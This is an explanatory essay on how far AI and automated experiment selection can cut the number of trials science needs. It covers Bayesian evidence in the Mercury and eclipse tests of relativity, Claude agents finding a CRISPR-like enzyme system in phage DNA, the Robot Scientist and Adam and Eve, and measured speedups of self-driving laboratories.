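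The match multiplied the odds in favour of Einstein's theory by about ten, assuming a dust cloud could have produced any excess from 0 to 100 arcseconds with equal probability. The dust cloud would then have had a 10% chance of producing a value within 5 arcseconds of the one observed, whereas Einstein's theory had no adjustable quantity and had to give 43. Someone who started at even odds would have reached 91% confidence in the theory, while someone who started at 1% would have reached only about 9%. Physicists who already found the theory compelling on other grounds could reasonably have considered it "clearly correct", as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, but this was less obvious to everyone else.

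Many scientists also discounted the match because Einstein knew the answer beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares call the insistence on new observations a crutch for a civilisation prone to hindsight bias and cheating. Under Bayes' rule, old data support a theory as strongly as new data would, provided nobody has shaped the theory to fit them. That condition is hard to check from outside, but testing a new prediction is one way to do it. Another is to hold back some of the data, as in *That Alien Message*, where scientists show gifted students only the first 32 rows of a picture and see how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Researchers can do the same with real data if they set some aside before anyone looks.

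The eclipse tested the effect of gravity on light, which Mercury's orbit could not. If light fell like ordinary matter under Newton's law, the Sun would bend it by 0.87 arcseconds. General relativity predicted 1.75. The two expeditions, to Brazil and to the island of Príncipe, reported 1.98 and 1.61 from their better photographs. Another telescope in Brazil gave 0.93, and the astronomers set that result aside because the instrument had apparently lost focus in the heat. Yudkowsky and Soares overstate the agreement when they say the measurements matched the theory "precisely", but the measurements did favour Einstein's value.

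The length of the eight-year wait also depends on the starting date. It counts from 1911, when Einstein published a prediction of roughly half the later value, but the finished theory was only three and a half years old in May 1919. A German expedition set out in 1914 to test the 1911 prediction, but the First World War began and Russia detained its members. If they had succeeded, they would probably have found that prediction wrong. Einstein corrected the error by finishing the theory, before anyone had measured the bending of light.

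This history supports Yudkowsky and Soares on their main point. For 56 years physicists lacked an idea, and more observations of Mercury would not have supplied it. Physicists also began applying the theory before the eclipse. Karl Schwarzschild used it to work out the gravity around a star within weeks of its completion, and Einstein applied it to the whole universe in 1917. But the idea drew on much richer data than three frames of an apple, including more than a century of careful astronomy and the laboratory work on light and electricity that led to Einstein's earlier theory, special relativity.

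The faster tests that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest also need equipment that nobody had in 1915. Comparing clocks on satellites, for example, might take less than a day, but the satellites would have to be built first.

Nobody in 1900 could have known that the records of Mercury's orbit contained evidence for curved space. Similarly, Kelly can't prove that existing data on ageing cells lack the explanation for ageing, and his critics can only refute him by finding it in those data.

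### A new enzyme system in old DNA data

Biology has enormous stores of data that nobody has examined closely. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that agents running its Claude models had searched one of them and found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the company's preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains why such systems go unnoticed. Ordinary search programs look for features specified beforehand. Human experts can spot other oddities, but they can't read billions of sequences.

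*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how AI agents searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, across 949 agent sessions. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for human reviewers.

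An agent made the discovery while pursuing a side investigation. It was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it noticed that a short stretch kept recurring. After counting the copies, it looked for a similar arrangement in systems that biologists already knew and in published papers. The system consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

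Other biologists soon disputed the credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published nothing on them, but it had used Claude for code and manuscripts and shared unpublished information with the model. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, said many researchers knew of these systems.

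Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) collected these statements and found no evidence that settles the matter.

Anthropic's descriptions differ a little on how much people guided the search. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely" on its own. According to the preprint, the search ran without people, and in a later stage the scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

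If the model had absorbed the Copenhagen team's results, or had help from people, its finding would be weaker evidence that AI can find new things in old data. Yoon and colleagues point to the session transcripts, which show the agent noticing the repeats in the raw sequence. The transcripts are good evidence that the agent read the pattern from the DNA, though they don't rule out a hint about where to look. Either way, the pattern was already in the database, and finding it there took no new experiment.

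Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, mentions a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the find "genuinely intriguing" and worth further study.

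The search reduced 1.9 billion clusters to 19 reports, few enough for a laboratory to follow up. Previously published measurements from one infected bacterium then showed that RNA from the repeats made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA after 15 minutes, so the virus evidently uses the repeats heavily. Anthropic's scientists showed in laboratory tests that the row of repeats produces separate short RNAs. They had not shown that the enzyme was active or that it worked on those RNAs, and in early October its function was still unknown.

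CRISPR went through the same stages. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987. In 2005, three groups compared the DNA between the repeats with sequence databases, found that some of it matched viruses and proposed that it protected bacteria against them. They needed no new experiment on bacteria to propose this, but it was still a guess. Two years later, researchers at the food company Danisco confirmed it by showing that bacteria gained and lost resistance as pieces of viral DNA were added and removed. Yoon and colleagues also have a guess, that the short RNAs direct the enzyme, but to test it they first need to find out whether the enzyme works at all.

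## How to choose the next experiment

Biologists who want to know what the new enzyme does could begin with any of dozens of tests, and a poor first choice could cost them weeks. Most researchers choose from experience. Statisticians have also developed a formal method, which Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, review. It runs in a loop:

1. List the possible answers and give each a probability.
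2. For every trial the laboratory could run, work out which results each answer predicts.
3. Score the trials.
4. Run the one with the best score.
5. Revise the probabilities with Bayes' rule.
6. Stop if one answer is probable enough or if no remaining trial is worth its cost. Otherwise return to step 2.

The usual score is the expected information gain:

expected information gain = H(now) − Σ p(result) × H(after that result)

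Here H is the entropy of the probabilities in step 1, and the sum runs over the possible results. Rainforth and colleagues show that the same number also measures how much knowing the answer would reduce the uncertainty about the result. A good trial is therefore one whose result nobody can predict now, but which anyone who knew the answer could predict. A coin toss scores zero because even someone who knew the answer couldn't predict how the coin would land.

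### Four causes of yellow plastic

Suppose a factory's plastic has started to turn yellow. The cause is light, oxygen, heat or a trace of metal, all equally likely, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. A chemist could make a batch in the dark under nitrogen. If it stays clear, the cause is light or oxygen, and if it turns yellow, the cause is heat or metal. Either result leaves two equally likely causes, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the trial yields 1 bit of information.

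The chemist could instead make a batch in the dark with ordinary air. The batch has a one in four chance of staying clear, which would settle the question. Otherwise three causes remain, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The expected entropy after the trial is therefore ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the expected gain is only 0.81 bits.

The nitrogen trial gives more information on average, but if it costs three times as much as any other trial, it yields only 0.33 bits per unit of money, against 0.81 for a cheap trial. The cheap trial is then the better choice. Using only cheap trials also costs less in total. Starting with nitrogen costs 3 units, plus 1 for a cheap trial to separate the remaining two causes, for a total of 4. Checking the causes one at a time with cheap trials costs 1, 2 or 3 units, depending on when the cause is found, and 2.25 on average. The nitrogen trial is worth buying only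 if it costs less than 1.25 times as much as the others.

Minimising cost doesn't necessarily minimise the number of trials. The cheaper plan takes 2.25 trials on average instead of 2, so if every batch took a week and only time mattered, the chemist should still start with nitrogen.

The savings can be much larger when one trial has many possible results. Sverchkov and Craven (2017), in *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, describe a study of gene regulation in yeast by Yeang and colleagues. In one part of the network, the existing data left 60 interactions ambiguous. For example, gene A might switch on gene B, which switched off gene C, or A might switch off B, which switched on C. The group ranked possible gene deletions by expected information gain and ran the top four for that part of the network. Each experiment measured changes in activity across many genes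 at once, and together the four resolved all 60 interactions.

### Searching for the best result

Researchers often look for the best result, such as the highest yield, rather than an explanation. The unknown is then a whole curve, such as yield against temperature, and there are too many possible curves to list. Bayesian optimisation uses a model to predict the result at each untested setting and estimate how uncertain each prediction is.

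The model is often a Gaussian process. It treats the yield at each temperature as a quantity with a bell-shaped spread of likely values, and it assumes that yields at neighbouring temperatures are strongly correlated, while yields at distant ones are nearly independent. Suppose a chemist expects about 50% at any temperature, give or take 20 points, and the first trial, at 200 degrees, gives 70%. Leaving out measurement noise, the model's prediction for another temperature is

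predicted yield = 50 + ρ × (70 − 50)

uncertainty = 20 × √(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the yields at the two temperatures. Close to 200 degrees, ρ is almost 1 and the model predicts nearly 70% with little uncertainty. Far away, ρ is almost 0 and the prediction falls back to 50%, give or take 20.

A chemist who always tested the highest predicted yield would never leave the neighbourhood of 200 degrees. The upper confidence bound, a common scoring rule, avoids this by adding a bonus for uncertainty:

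score = predicted yield + κ × uncertainty

The number κ sets how adventurous the search is. If the correlation falls to 0.61 over 20 degrees, three candidates on the hotter side compare as follows:

| Temperature | Correlation with 200° | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score if κ = 0.5 | Score if κ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 210° | 0.88 | 68 | 9 | 72 | 77 |
| 220° | 0.61 | 62 | 16 | 70 | 78 |
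| 240° | 0.14 | 53 | 20 | 63 | 73 |

With κ at 0.5 the next trial is at 210 degrees, and with κ at 1 it is at 220. After that trial, the model recalculates the whole curve with the new result and scores every temperature again.

A chemist with a different goal would run a different trial. To map how yield depends on temperature, the chemist would ignore the predicted yield and test at 240 degrees, where the uncertainty is greatest. To decide between two theories, the chemist needs a temperature at which they disagree. If one theory predicts that the catalyst breaks down at 300 degrees and the other predicts that it survives, the chemist would test above 300 degrees. A search for the best yield might never test there if both theories predict a poor yield.

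*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of automated experiments, makes the same distinction between improving a property, mapping a response and telling hypotheses apart, because these goals end in different decisions and so need different selection rules. If an algorithm finds a good recipe in a third of the usual trials, that is only weak evidence that it could reduce the trials needed to settle a theoretical question by as much.

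### The Robot Scientist

Ross King and colleagues at Aberystwyth University built a machine to decide between hypotheses and gave it a problem in yeast genetics. Around 30% of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes had no known function. Biologists can grow strains that each lack one gene. If the missing gene is needed to make an essential chemical, the strain can't grow on basic food, but adding the right ingredient may let it recover.

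In an example from Craven's (2009) *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, a yeast strain without the gene YPR060C didn't grow on basic food, alone or with added chorismate, but grew with added prephenate. Yeast normally turns chorismate into prephenate, so the missing gene is probably needed for that step.

The machine stored information about yeast as logical statements. *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) explains that it predicted growth if a chain of reactions led from the food to three essential amino acids, and no growth otherwise. It could therefore predict the result of each trial under each hypothesis. When a strain failed to grow, it also reasoned backwards to propose reactions that the missing gene might have controlled.

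Each hypothesis had a probability and each trial had a price, the cost of its chemicals. The machine looked for the trial with the lowest expected cost of finishing the whole job:

expected cost = price of this trial + p(growth) × expected cost after growth + p(no growth) × expected cost after no growth

This method gave the costs of 4 and 2.25 for the yellow plastic. An exact answer requires working through every possible sequence of trials and results, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of hypotheses grows. The machine instead used the entropy of the hypotheses that would remain to estimate how many more trials it would need, and multiplied that number by the average price of a trial.

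For the first test, described in Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the team chose eight genes whose functions biologists already knew. The robot could add any of nine chemicals, singly or in pairs, which made 45 possible experiments for each gene and 360 in all. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days. Simulations suggested that five rounds, or ten days, would identify most of the genes, so the team set a limit of five rounds.

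*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2004) reported that its method for choosing experiments cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

The hundredfold figure refers to money, and much of it may come from a single chemical. On the university's scale of relative costs, phosphoenolpyruvate was rated 9,375 and the cheapest chemical 10. A robot choosing evenly among the 45 combinations would use phosphoenolpyruvate in a fifth of its experiments and spend almost 90% of its budget on it. Excluding it would cut the average cost about eightfold. The method also needed fewer rounds than either alternative to reach a given accuracy, but that reduction was far less than a hundredfold.

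The team also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. According to the passage of the *Nature* paper that Craven quotes, the robot and the best human didn't differ significantly in the number of rounds they needed to reach a given accuracy. The argument with Kelly depends on whether the robot needs fewer trials per answer than a capable researcher, and here it saved roughly none. That is still a good result for a simple formula, which might have saved trials for the other eight people.

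Cleaner equipment would have helped more. About a quarter of the robot's readings of growth or no growth were wrong, mostly because it worked in unsterile air and cultures contaminated each other. At that error rate, a yes/no test yields at most about a fifth as much information as a reliable one, and no choice of experiments could have made up for that loss.

### Adam's new hypotheses

In late 2005 the group took delivery of a larger, almost fully automatic machine, which it named Adam. (Many accounts also call the 2004 machine Adam, although people still had to carry its plates to and from the incubator.) The new machine could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, each lasting about four days (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010, *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*).

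This time Adam worked on 13 "orphan" enzymes, which yeast evidently makes but whose genes nobody had identified. To form hypotheses, it looked for genes that code for the same enzyme in other species and then searched yeast's DNA for similar ones. A gene from the brown rat, for example, led it to three candidates in yeast. It then grew strains that each lacked one candidate, with and without chemicals related to the enzyme, and compared their growth with that of normal yeast.

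Adam produced 20 hypotheses this way, and its experiments supported most of them. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, King counts twelve conclusions as new to science, seven as already known and one as apparently wrong. The group confirmed the three rat-derived candidates by hand.

The new findings took many trials. Geneticists had already found the genes whose loss stops yeast growing, and removing one of the others usually changes growth only slightly. Detecting such small effects takes many repeats, because halving the random error in an average requires four times as many measurements. Adam recorded 26,495 growth curves, about 1,300 per hypothesis, which was practical because the robot could grow hundreds of tiny cultures side by side.

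King also points out that Adam counted only the cost of chemicals, and that a better version would have counted time. Counting time can change which trial comes first, as in the yellow plastic example.

### Eve and the untested compounds

The group's next robot, Eve, searched for drugs. Drug companies usually begin by testing every compound in a large collection, in any order, against a target such as an enzyme that a parasite needs. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes how Eve was designed to stop before testing the whole collection. Eve tests part of the collection at random, retests the promising compounds and fits a model that predicts activity from chemical structure. It then picks compounds whose predicted activity and uncertainty are both high, much as in the search for the best temperature. It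 chooses them in batches of 64 because testing one at a time would waste the equipment.

To measure the savings, the team first tested all 14,400 compounds in one collection. They then replayed the results on a computer, revealing each one only when Eve's method selected that compound. They counted every untested compound as a saving, then subtracted for missed hits and for the time spent on extra rounds. For one malaria enzyme, the best point to stop was after testing between a third and a half of the collection. That is two to three times fewer tests than screening the whole collection, which uses no information to choose compounds, but it misses some active compounds.

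Eve's best-known result came from the older method of testing every compound. The team used it on about 1,600 approved drugs, a set they considered too small for selective testing. One compound, TNP-470, which had previously been investigated against cancer, blocked an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* at about a thousandth of the concentration needed to block the human version. The discovery depended more on the design of the test, which used yeast cells carrying either the parasite's gene for the enzyme or the human one, than on the order of the trials.

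*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces two lines of research back to these machines. Adam led to systems that test explicit hypotheses, and Eve led to self-driving laboratories, in which an algorithm selects experiments and machines carry them out.

### When the right answer is not on the list

Adam's apparent mistake concerned a gene called YIL033C. It predicted that the gene coded for an enzyme called glutaminase and tested this with 11 chemicals, and the results agreed. But the gene also codes for part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same results. Adam's model of yeast contained no regulation of this kind, so it couldn't consider the alternative or look for a trial that would separate the two. (Sparkes and colleagues note that the gene may do both jobs.)

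Choosing experiments by expected information gain makes it hard to discover that a theory is wrong about something it treats as certain. Suppose that, according to the accepted theory, a drug lowers blood pressure by an unknown amount and has no effect on heart rate. Measuring blood pressure then has a positive expected information gain, while measuring heart rate has none, because the theory already rules out an effect. If the drug does affect heart rate, a researcher who always runs the trial with the highest expected gain will keep measuring blood pressure and never discover the effect, however many trials they run. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove this for a case with two possible experiments in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*.

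Current AI models can fall into a similar trap. Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, ran 32 simulated campaigns with each of two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol. The task was to find the equation of a curve that declined smoothly except for one narrow peak. The peak covered 7% of the range, and the starting data missed it. In each of 12 rounds, the model proposed equations and chose two settings to measure.

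Choosing settings at random would have reached the peak region in 82% of the campaigns. Sonnet 5.5 reached it in 59% and GPT-6.1-Sol in 3%. Both models had fitted smooth curves that agreed around the peak and differed mainly at one end of the range, so measuring where the curves disagreed moved the search away from the peak. GPT-6.1-Sol followed the disagreement more closely and never found the right equation. Always measuring in the middle of the widest gap reached the peak region every time, though this method had the advantage of information about which of the three variables mattered.

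The models had no tools for calculation, and the task was designed to expose this weakness. But the same problem can arise in real campaigns, and a safeguard that takes little extra work is to run some trials where the current theory predicts nothing of interest.

Ma and colleagues tried a more efficient remedy. Their program proposes a change to the theory together with an experiment that would show whether the change is needed. It favours experiments whose predicted results the old theory couldn't match with any values of its constants. In one example, a response looked linear over the range already tested, so the program tested 2.6 times beyond that range, where the response levelled off.

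They compared methods on 400 simulated systems, each with a mechanism that the starting theory might lack, and allowed up to 32 experiments:

| Method | Correct mechanism found | Experiments used, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread experiments evenly | 47% | 30.9 |
| Test where the candidate theories disagree | 58% | 28.7 |
| Propose a change and a test for it together | 89.5% | 18.7 |

In this comparison, testing the disagreements worked better than spreading experiments evenly, the opposite of what Cang's result would suggest. This is probably because Cang's peak had almost no effect outside its own narrow region, whereas many of the missing mechanisms here affected results over a wide range.

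The program could build the missing mechanism from a stock of parts that Ma and colleagues supplied. When they removed the necessary part, the program correctly reported in 88% of cases that the remaining parts were not enough, and in 5.5% it settled on a wrong theory. It could not invent the missing part, so somebody still had to think of the new idea, as with the orbit of Mercury.

### Looking only one step ahead

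Even when the right answer is on the list, the highest-scoring trial isn't always the best one to run first. Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a sample of cells is alive and has a dye that stains either living cells or dead ones, but the label has come off. If she stains only the sample, she can't interpret the result, because a stained cell could be either. If she tries the dye only on cells known to be alive, she learns what it stains but nothing about the sample. Each trial alone has an expected information gain of zero about whether the sample is alive, but she can find out by doing both.

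A method that looks only one step ahead would reject both in favour of any test with a positive score, even one that is right only 60% of the time. Reaching 99% confidence with that test would take about 60 trials on average, instead of two with the dye. Researchers calibrate their instruments first because they can see what calibration will make possible later. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem that a trial that yields little immediately may be necessary for a much better one later.

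The remedy is to score whole sequences of trials. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), for example, trains a program to maximise the total information from a campaign rather than from the next trial alone. But the number of cases grows quickly with each step. With 100 possible trials and ten possible results for each, looking one step ahead means scoring 100 cases. Looking two steps ahead means scoring each possible second trial after every combination of first trial and result, or 100,000 cases. Looking three steps ahead means scoring 100 million.

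### Computing instead of testing

Scoring a single trial can also be slow. The expected information gain is an average over possible results, and for each result the computer has to average again over all the hypotheses. Rainforth and colleagues report that the error in the standard simulation estimate usually shrinks no faster than the inverse cube root of the computing effort, so ten times the precision takes at least a thousand times the computation. They think this burden is probably the biggest historical reason few laboratories use the method.

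Faster reasoning can therefore reduce the number of trials as well as the time between them, so Kelly's objection is incomplete. But the returns diminish steeply. Reasoning a thousand times faster allows one more step of looking ahead in the example with 100 trials, and makes the standard simulation ten times more precise.

The savings from one more step depend on the problem. It would cut the biologist's trials from about 60 to two, but it wouldn't improve on the nitrogen trial for the yellow plastic if all trials cost the same. The 2005 paper by King's group cites a proof that near-optimal plans for problems like the yeast task take only a moderate amount of computation, so extra speed would add little there.

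The length of each trial also affects how much time there is to choose the next one. A yeast culture takes about a day, which leaves plenty of time to calculate. King's group also considered controlling chemical reactions with laser pulses, where a trial takes about a second. For such cases, *Deep Adaptive Design* (2021) trains a neural network on simulated experiments beforehand, so that it can choose each real one almost instantly. Kriz and colleagues have trained a language model on a similar principle, using the game Twenty Questions.

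With more computing, researchers can also consider more hypotheses, which reduces the risk of leaving out the right one. Ma and colleagues tested this by giving one method a larger library of possible mechanisms. It fitted 422 candidate theories to each system, about ten times as many as the method that tested disagreements, and used nine times the computing time. It found the correct mechanism in 77% of cases instead of 58%, with slightly fewer experiments. The program that proposed changes and tests together did better still, with less than a fifth of that computing time and eight fewer experiments per system.

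## How many trials self-driving laboratories have saved

Extra computing before each trial is worthwhile only if it leads to better choices of trial. Most measurements of this come from self-driving laboratories, which nearly always choose their trials by Bayesian optimisation. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, collected published measurements of how many trials this saves. The median saving was sixfold, and the range was 1.3-fold to 100-fold. The size of the saving depends on the method used for comparison, which was usually random choice.

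Other well-known figures for these laboratories measure output. For example, *Sustainable Materials Design With Multi‐Modal Artificial Intelligence* reports that the A-Lab made 36 of 57 target materials in 17 days, but that figure doesn't show how many trials another planner would have needed.

### Two ways to measure an advantage

Researchers mostly report one of two ratios:

acceleration factor = trials the reference method needs to reach a target ÷ trials the tested method needs

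enhancement factor = best result of the tested method after n trials ÷ best result of the reference method after n trials

Suppose that after 20 trials an algorithm has found a glue that holds 30 kilograms, while random search has found one that holds 25. The enhancement factor is 1.2. If random search needs 120 trials to match the algorithm's glue, the acceleration factor is 6. The two factors differ so much because the last improvements are the hardest to find by chance.

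Random search makes a convenient reference because its progress is easy to calculate. If a share q of all recipes is good enough, the chance that n random trials all miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the typical number of trials:

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − q)

Finding a recipe in the top 1% takes 69 random trials, and finding one in the top 0.1% takes 693. An algorithm with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 12 and 116 trials, respectively.

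The enhancement factor has a maximum that doesn't depend on the algorithm. If a typical recipe gives a yield of 50% and the best possible one gives 100%, no method can do more than twice as well as a typical random trial. The factor also changes with the measurement scale. A melting point of 200°C is twice one of 100°C, but in kelvin the ratio is only 1.3. Adesiji and colleagues therefore consider the acceleration factor better for comparing algorithms, and it is also the ratio relevant to the argument with Kelly.

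### What the review found

The review covers 42 studies with 63 benchmarks and lists 33 acceleration factors from three kinds of test. Seven come from tests labelled as physical comparisons, in which a laboratory ran one campaign with the algorithm and another with the reference method. Seven come from tests on computer models of materials. The other 19 come from replays of finished experiments, like the one King's group ran with Eve's compounds. One replay used a table of 2,121 catalysts made from mixtures of metals.

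Replays require no new experiments, and the researchers know the best answer in advance. But the algorithm can choose only from recipes that somebody has already tested, and repeating a trial gives the same reading because the table stores a fixed, noisy measurement for each recipe.

Adesiji and colleagues report that the acceleration factor tends to rise with the number of variables. This is to be expected, because random search draws from all the recipes that extra variables make possible, while a model can learn that some variables hardly matter. One group's method needed a third as many trials as random search for a problem with five variables and a fifteenth as many for one with ten.

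Across all the studies, though, acceleration increases only weakly with the number of variables. The median is 2.5 for problems with up to three variables, 10 for those with four and 7.4 for those with more. Among the studies that used random search as the reference, the three medians are 5, 5 and 6.2. The supposed "blessing of dimensionality" is plausible, but these data hardly establish it.

The enhancement factor peaks fairly consistently after about 10 to 20 trials per variable, or 60 to 120 trials for a recipe with six variables. Early on, the model has too little data to choose well. Later, random search catches up, because the order of the trials stops mattering once they cover most of the possibilities. At the peak, the algorithm's best result was usually between one and two times as good as that of random search. Some studies instead counted how many good candidates each method found,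 and the factor in those studies reached 23.

### 1,800 barrels against 100

Gongora, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design*, tested how many trials a self-driving laboratory could save with real objects. They wanted a small plastic structure that absorbs as much energy as possible when crushed, like a car's crumple zone. Their "crossed barrels" are two discs joined by slanting hollow columns. Designs differ only in the number of columns, their radius, the thickness of their walls and the angle of twist. Computers predict the toughness of these structures poorly, because the columns buckle, press against each other and snap at small printing flaws.

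Five 3D printers made the barrels, and a robot arm carried each one to a scale and then to a crushing machine. The team first tested three copies of each of 600 designs in a grid, for a total of 1,800 trials. They then ran six campaigns of 100 trials each, in which an algorithm chose the designs. To compare the outcomes, they printed ten copies of the design predicted to be best from each campaign. Five of the six designs were tougher than the one predicted to be best from the grid.

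The review's factor of 18 comes from this comparison. In a further campaign, which used the printers in parallel, the algorithm matched the grid's result after 32 trials and beat it after 64. The grid took 1,800 trials, so the saving at 32 trials is a factor of about 56. Gongora and colleagues note that they ran more than 2,500 trials to show that 32 were enough.

Both factors depend heavily on the grid. If the team had tested each design once, the grid would have taken 600 trials and the factor of 18 would have been 6. Repeating the tests served a purpose, because the toughness of identical barrels varied by about 13%, but a much smaller set of trials might also have done well. In the team's simulations with noise, 100 trials spread evenly over the possible designs typically reached 75% of the best toughness, compared with over 90% for the algorithm. This is a real advantage for the algorithm,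 but a much smaller one than the comparison with 1,800 trials implies.

Another group later replayed the grid's results with random search as the reference. The review lists factors of 2, 4 and 8 for three versions of the algorithm. Factors for the same set of barrels now range from 2 to 56, though they aren't directly comparable because the target also differed.

### A hundredfold saving on a computer

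The review's highest factor, 100, comes from *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties* (MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues, 2022). The laboratory, Ada, made thin palladium films by heating a liquid mixture on glass. The aim was to find the best trade-offs between high conductivity and low heating temperature. The algorithm controlled four variables: the blend of two fuels, the ratio of fuel to oxidiser, the concentration and the temperature.

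Ada made 253 films, at about two an hour. Its campaigns lowered the temperature needed for this technique from 250 degrees to about 190, which is cool enough to coat some plastics. This result came from physical experiments, and the team confirmed it with a different coating method.

The factor of 100 comes from a simulation, not from physical experiments. At Ada's pace, making 10,000 randomly chosen films would have taken almost seven months of work around the clock. The team instead fitted a model to the 253 results and used it to compare the algorithm with random search. Without noise, the algorithm needed fewer than 100 simulated films to outperform 10,000 random ones. With realistic noise, it still outperformed random search, but by less.

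The simulated laboratory also suited the algorithm because it was a Gaussian process, the same kind of model that the algorithm uses to predict untested recipes, so it largely fitted the algorithm's assumptions. Real films could behave in ways that don't show up in 253 results. The saving in this simulation is the only one in the review that reaches the hundredfold saving conjectured in *Think Twice*, and it is measured against choosing recipes at random.

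### The reference method

Sorting the review's 33 acceleration factors by reference method shows how much the choice matters:

| Compared with | Number of results | Median acceleration factor | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random search | 19 | 5 | 2 to 100 |
| A grid or other evenly spread plan | 6 | 35 | 2.5 to 61 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4 to 20 |
| People | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

In the data from Adesiji and colleagues, self-driving laboratories have a median speedup of 5 over random sampling. Adesiji and colleagues give this speedup as 6 in their conclusion, but that is the median across all four comparison groups.

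The groups cover different materials, so the reference method may not explain the whole gap between 5 and 35. But a grid can be worse than random search. *Building a “Hello World” for self-driving labs* describes a small teaching laboratory that mixes coloured light to match a target. Bayesian optimisation usually needed the fewest trials, followed by random search and then the grid. A grid with five values for each of three variables takes 125 trials. If only one variable matters, the grid tests each of that variable's five values 25 times, while 125 random trials test 125 different values of it.

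An evenly spread plan can also make the savings look too large if the algorithm learns from it. A laboratory called Smart Dope searched for quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light, with nine variables to adjust. The best of its first 150 trials, which were evenly spread, had a light yield of 151%. (Yields above 100% are possible because one absorbed photon can release two.) An algorithm trained on those results then reached 158% in four more rounds. The review divides 150 by 4 to get an acceleration factor of 37.5, which leaves the 150 training trials out of the algorithm's total.

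But the algorithm was given all 150 results before it chose its first trial. If those are counted, it used 154 trials to beat a plan that used 150, so it saved none. The algorithm was still useful, because four trials as arbitrary as the first 150 would have had only a 4 in 154 chance, or about 2.6%, of including the best result of all. The result therefore shows that the algorithm learned a lot from its data, but not that a laboratory starting without data would need 37 times fewer trials.

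Many studies don't count the work done before a campaign starts, as Adesiji and colleagues point out. Somebody has to build the equipment, get it working and decide how far each variable may range. Ada's makers, for example, had already identified two fuels that gave conductive films below 300 degrees. This preparation takes trials, but it can serve many later campaigns. Chemists also put much of their knowledge into it, which helps both the algorithm and random search, so comparing the two doesn't show how many trials that knowledge saved.

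### The target and the missing failures

The acceleration factor also depends on where researchers set the target. *Autonomous optimization of non-aqueous Li-ion battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation* (Dave, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) describes Clio, a robot that mixes and tests battery electrolytes. Clio tested 42 of more than 1,000 possible mixtures of three solvents and a salt, and found one that was about 40% more conductive than a standard mixture.

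Dave and colleagues calculated the acceleration by running the algorithm and random search on a computer model of the same liquids. The algorithm had almost no advantage in reaching 95% of the best conductivity, but it was six times faster at reaching 98.5% and ten times faster at finding the best mixture. After 40 trials, its best mixture was only about 2.5% better than the one found at random. Good mixtures were common in this set, so random search would have been enough for an engineer who would accept any of them.

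All three accelerations are correct, and any of them could be a paper's headline figure. In the review's simulations, the acceleration factor kept rising until the algorithm found the best recipe, so a more demanding target gives a higher factor.

Selective reporting may raise the published numbers further. Of 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, only about 40% measured how well their algorithms performed. A group whose algorithm did no better than chance has little reason to report it, and none of the 33 acceleration factors is below 1.3. Yet planners can do worse than chance, as Cang's language models did when they missed the narrow peak. A typical campaign may therefore save less than the review's median suggests, though nobody has measured by how much.

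### Algorithms against people

The most useful reference method for the argument with Kelly is a capable researcher, but only two of the 33 acceleration factors involve people. Both are 1.3, and neither is a good test.

*Tuning of Bayesian optimization for materials synthesis* (Nakayama, Shimizu and colleagues, 2022) simulated a search for the best temperature at which to make a material. According to the review, people needed 13 or 14 simulated trials, and the algorithm needed ten once the researchers had given it suitable settings. With only one variable, a person can plot the results and see where the peak probably is, which leaves an algorithm little room to improve. The gap should be larger with more variables, according to the review, but this study didn't test that.

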